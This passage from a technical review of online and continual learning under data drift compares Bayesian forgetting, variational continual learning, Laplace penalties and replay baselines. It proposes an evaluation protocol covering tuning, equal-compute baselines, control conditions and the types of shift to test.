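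The paper explains the difference using gradients. A small training step changes the loss on old data by roughly minus the step size times the inner product of the old-data gradient and the gradient used for the step. Suppose the old data have gradient (1, 0) and the new data (−0.5, 1). A step on the new data alone raises the old loss by 0.5 times the step size. A step on the average of the two gradients, (0.25, 0.5), lowers it by 0.25 times the step size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the new data alone also lowers the old loss, so replay adds little.

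### Recent windows and large pretrained networks

None of the comparisons above retrains a model on a stored window of recent batches. The closest is Li and colleagues' fresh start, which is equivalent to a window of one batch. The data in their image experiments shifted every three batches, so a three-batch window might have done considerably better. In the running example, the best window comes within about 12% of BF's error at all three intervals, so forgetting methods need to be compared with this control to establish that maintaining a posterior is worthwhile.

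It also seems that no one has tested VCL, LP and BF side by side on a large pretrained network under drift. The closest test is the location-guessing experiment of Titsias and colleagues on 37 million photographs, which used a ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network pretrained on ImageNet. It applied BF only to the last layer and did not include VCL or LP.

For large language models, the evidence is more indirect. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) fits a Bayesian version of low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy from 77.7% to 81.6% on questions like those in training and from 48.3% to 50.6% on health questions, but lowered it from 41.2% to 37.5% on engineering questions. These results measure one fitted model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions. They don't test whether a posterior remains useful as a prior after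 many updates, which is where VCL and LP have problems. Earlier work that applied Laplace penalties to pretrained models measured retention instead of tracking.

### A protocol for testing a new online method

The first step is to decide whether the method is meant to retain old tasks or track changing data, because this determines the role of exact updating as a baseline. An approximate learner tries to match exact updating when old tasks still matter, whereas an adaptive learner has to beat it when only the next batch matters. Evaluations of a method meant to do both should report accuracy on all earlier tasks and one-step-ahead error, using the same settings.

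To test tracking, the learner should predict each batch before training on it. Titsias and colleagues note that the total log-loss of these predictions is the length of the message needed to transmit all the labels when the sender and receiver both run the learner. Overconfidence after a change makes this message longer, even when accuracy hardly falls. In their image experiments, Li and colleagues tested each method only after it had trained on the current batch, so they never measured the first predictions after a shift, when a slow learner does worst.

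A small synthetic stream is a good first check for a tracking method. Li and colleagues drew 20 points from the line y = 0.7x − 0.5 and then 20 from y = −0.7x + 0.5. The two lines average to zero, so an exact learner fits a nearly flat line that matches neither half of the data. A tracking method that can't recover the second line is unlikely to work for a neural network on drifting data.

#### Tuning

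Every forgetting rate, hazard rate and penalty weight should be chosen using data that precede the test stream. Li and colleagues used the first month of malware data, and Duran-Martin and colleagues used their earliest electricity readings. The search should give every method a similar number of trials and include values near λ = 0 and λ = 1. Reporting the score of the best rate in hindsight, clearly labelled as such, also helps. For the Australian electricity data, that score would have shown how much of BF's error came from the choice of λ.

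Li and colleagues chose the noise variance that suited VCL on the electricity and basketball data and used it for every other method. This gave VCL an advantage, so BF's true lead on those data sets may be larger than reported. λ sets the length of the memory in batches, so all methods must use the same batch size, or λ must be converted.

#### Memory and computation

A learner without replay may still use a lot of memory. At four bytes per entry, the covariance matrix of a Kalman filter over 2,048 features takes up as much space as about 5,500 uncompressed CIFAR images, so a fair comparison would let a replay baseline store that many.

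Titsias and colleagues describe a rule that Ghunaim and co-authors proposed in 2023 to account for computation. The data stream continues during each update, so a method that takes twice as long per update can update only half as often. Under this rule, simple replay beat more elaborate continual-learning methods.

Giving the baselines equal compute can also strengthen them. Beam search with K = 6 fits 12 posteriors per batch. With about the same compute, a researcher could run 12 BF learners with different forgetting factors and follow whichever has predicted best recently. Duran-Martin and colleagues include such mixtures of experts in their BONE framework. If beam search can't beat this mixture, its advantage over a single BF learner may come from trying several forgetting rates at once.

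#### Controls

Each control rules out a different explanation for a good score:

| Control | What it rules out if the new method clearly beats it |
|---|---|
| No forgetting (λ = 1) | The stream hardly changes, or the change does no harm |
| Fresh start at every batch | Old data are worthless on this stream |
| Retraining on a recent window | A short memory is enough, without a posterior |
| BF or a random walk with a fixed, tuned rate | Steady forgetting is enough, without detecting changes |
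| Gradient descent, with and without replay | Ordinary training or stored examples explain the gain |
| Repeating the last label | Successive labels are simply alike |

In simulations, where the changepoints are known, a learner that restarts at each true change is also a useful reference point. In the running example, it shows how much the predictions could still improve with better changepoint detection. It isn't always the best possible learner, because a restarted network also loses whatever the old and new regimes share.

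The baselines need to use the same model and parameter update as the new method wherever possible. If a method uses a Kalman update and its VCL baseline uses noisy gradients, a difference in scores could come from the optimiser. VCL and LP also need enough training passes to converge, and LP needs a tuned penalty weight.

#### Size and spacing of shifts

One stream can't show when a method works. A reasonable set includes a stream with no change, one with rare jumps, one with gradual drift, and one in which the frequency of change varies. The stream with no change shows how much performance a method loses when the data are stable. In the shuffled CIFAR-100 test of Titsias and colleagues, for example, a fixed drift rate lowered accuracy. Varying the size of the jumps also matters, because ordinary sequential training may be enough for small changes.

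Comparisons should run every method on the same streams, using several streams and several random seeds. The difference between two methods on each stream is then more informative than their separate averages, because some streams are harder than others for all methods.

#### Naming the baseline

A paper should state the update behind each label, since the 2026 survey *The Bayesian Reflex* uses "VCL" for an update with a forgetting factor, while Adel uses it for the plain recursion. The name is best kept for the plain recursion, where λ = 1. On the gas-sensor data, exact updating has an error of 24.90 and BF has an error of 11.40, so a reader who confuses the two could misjudge the baseline's error by more than a factor of two.
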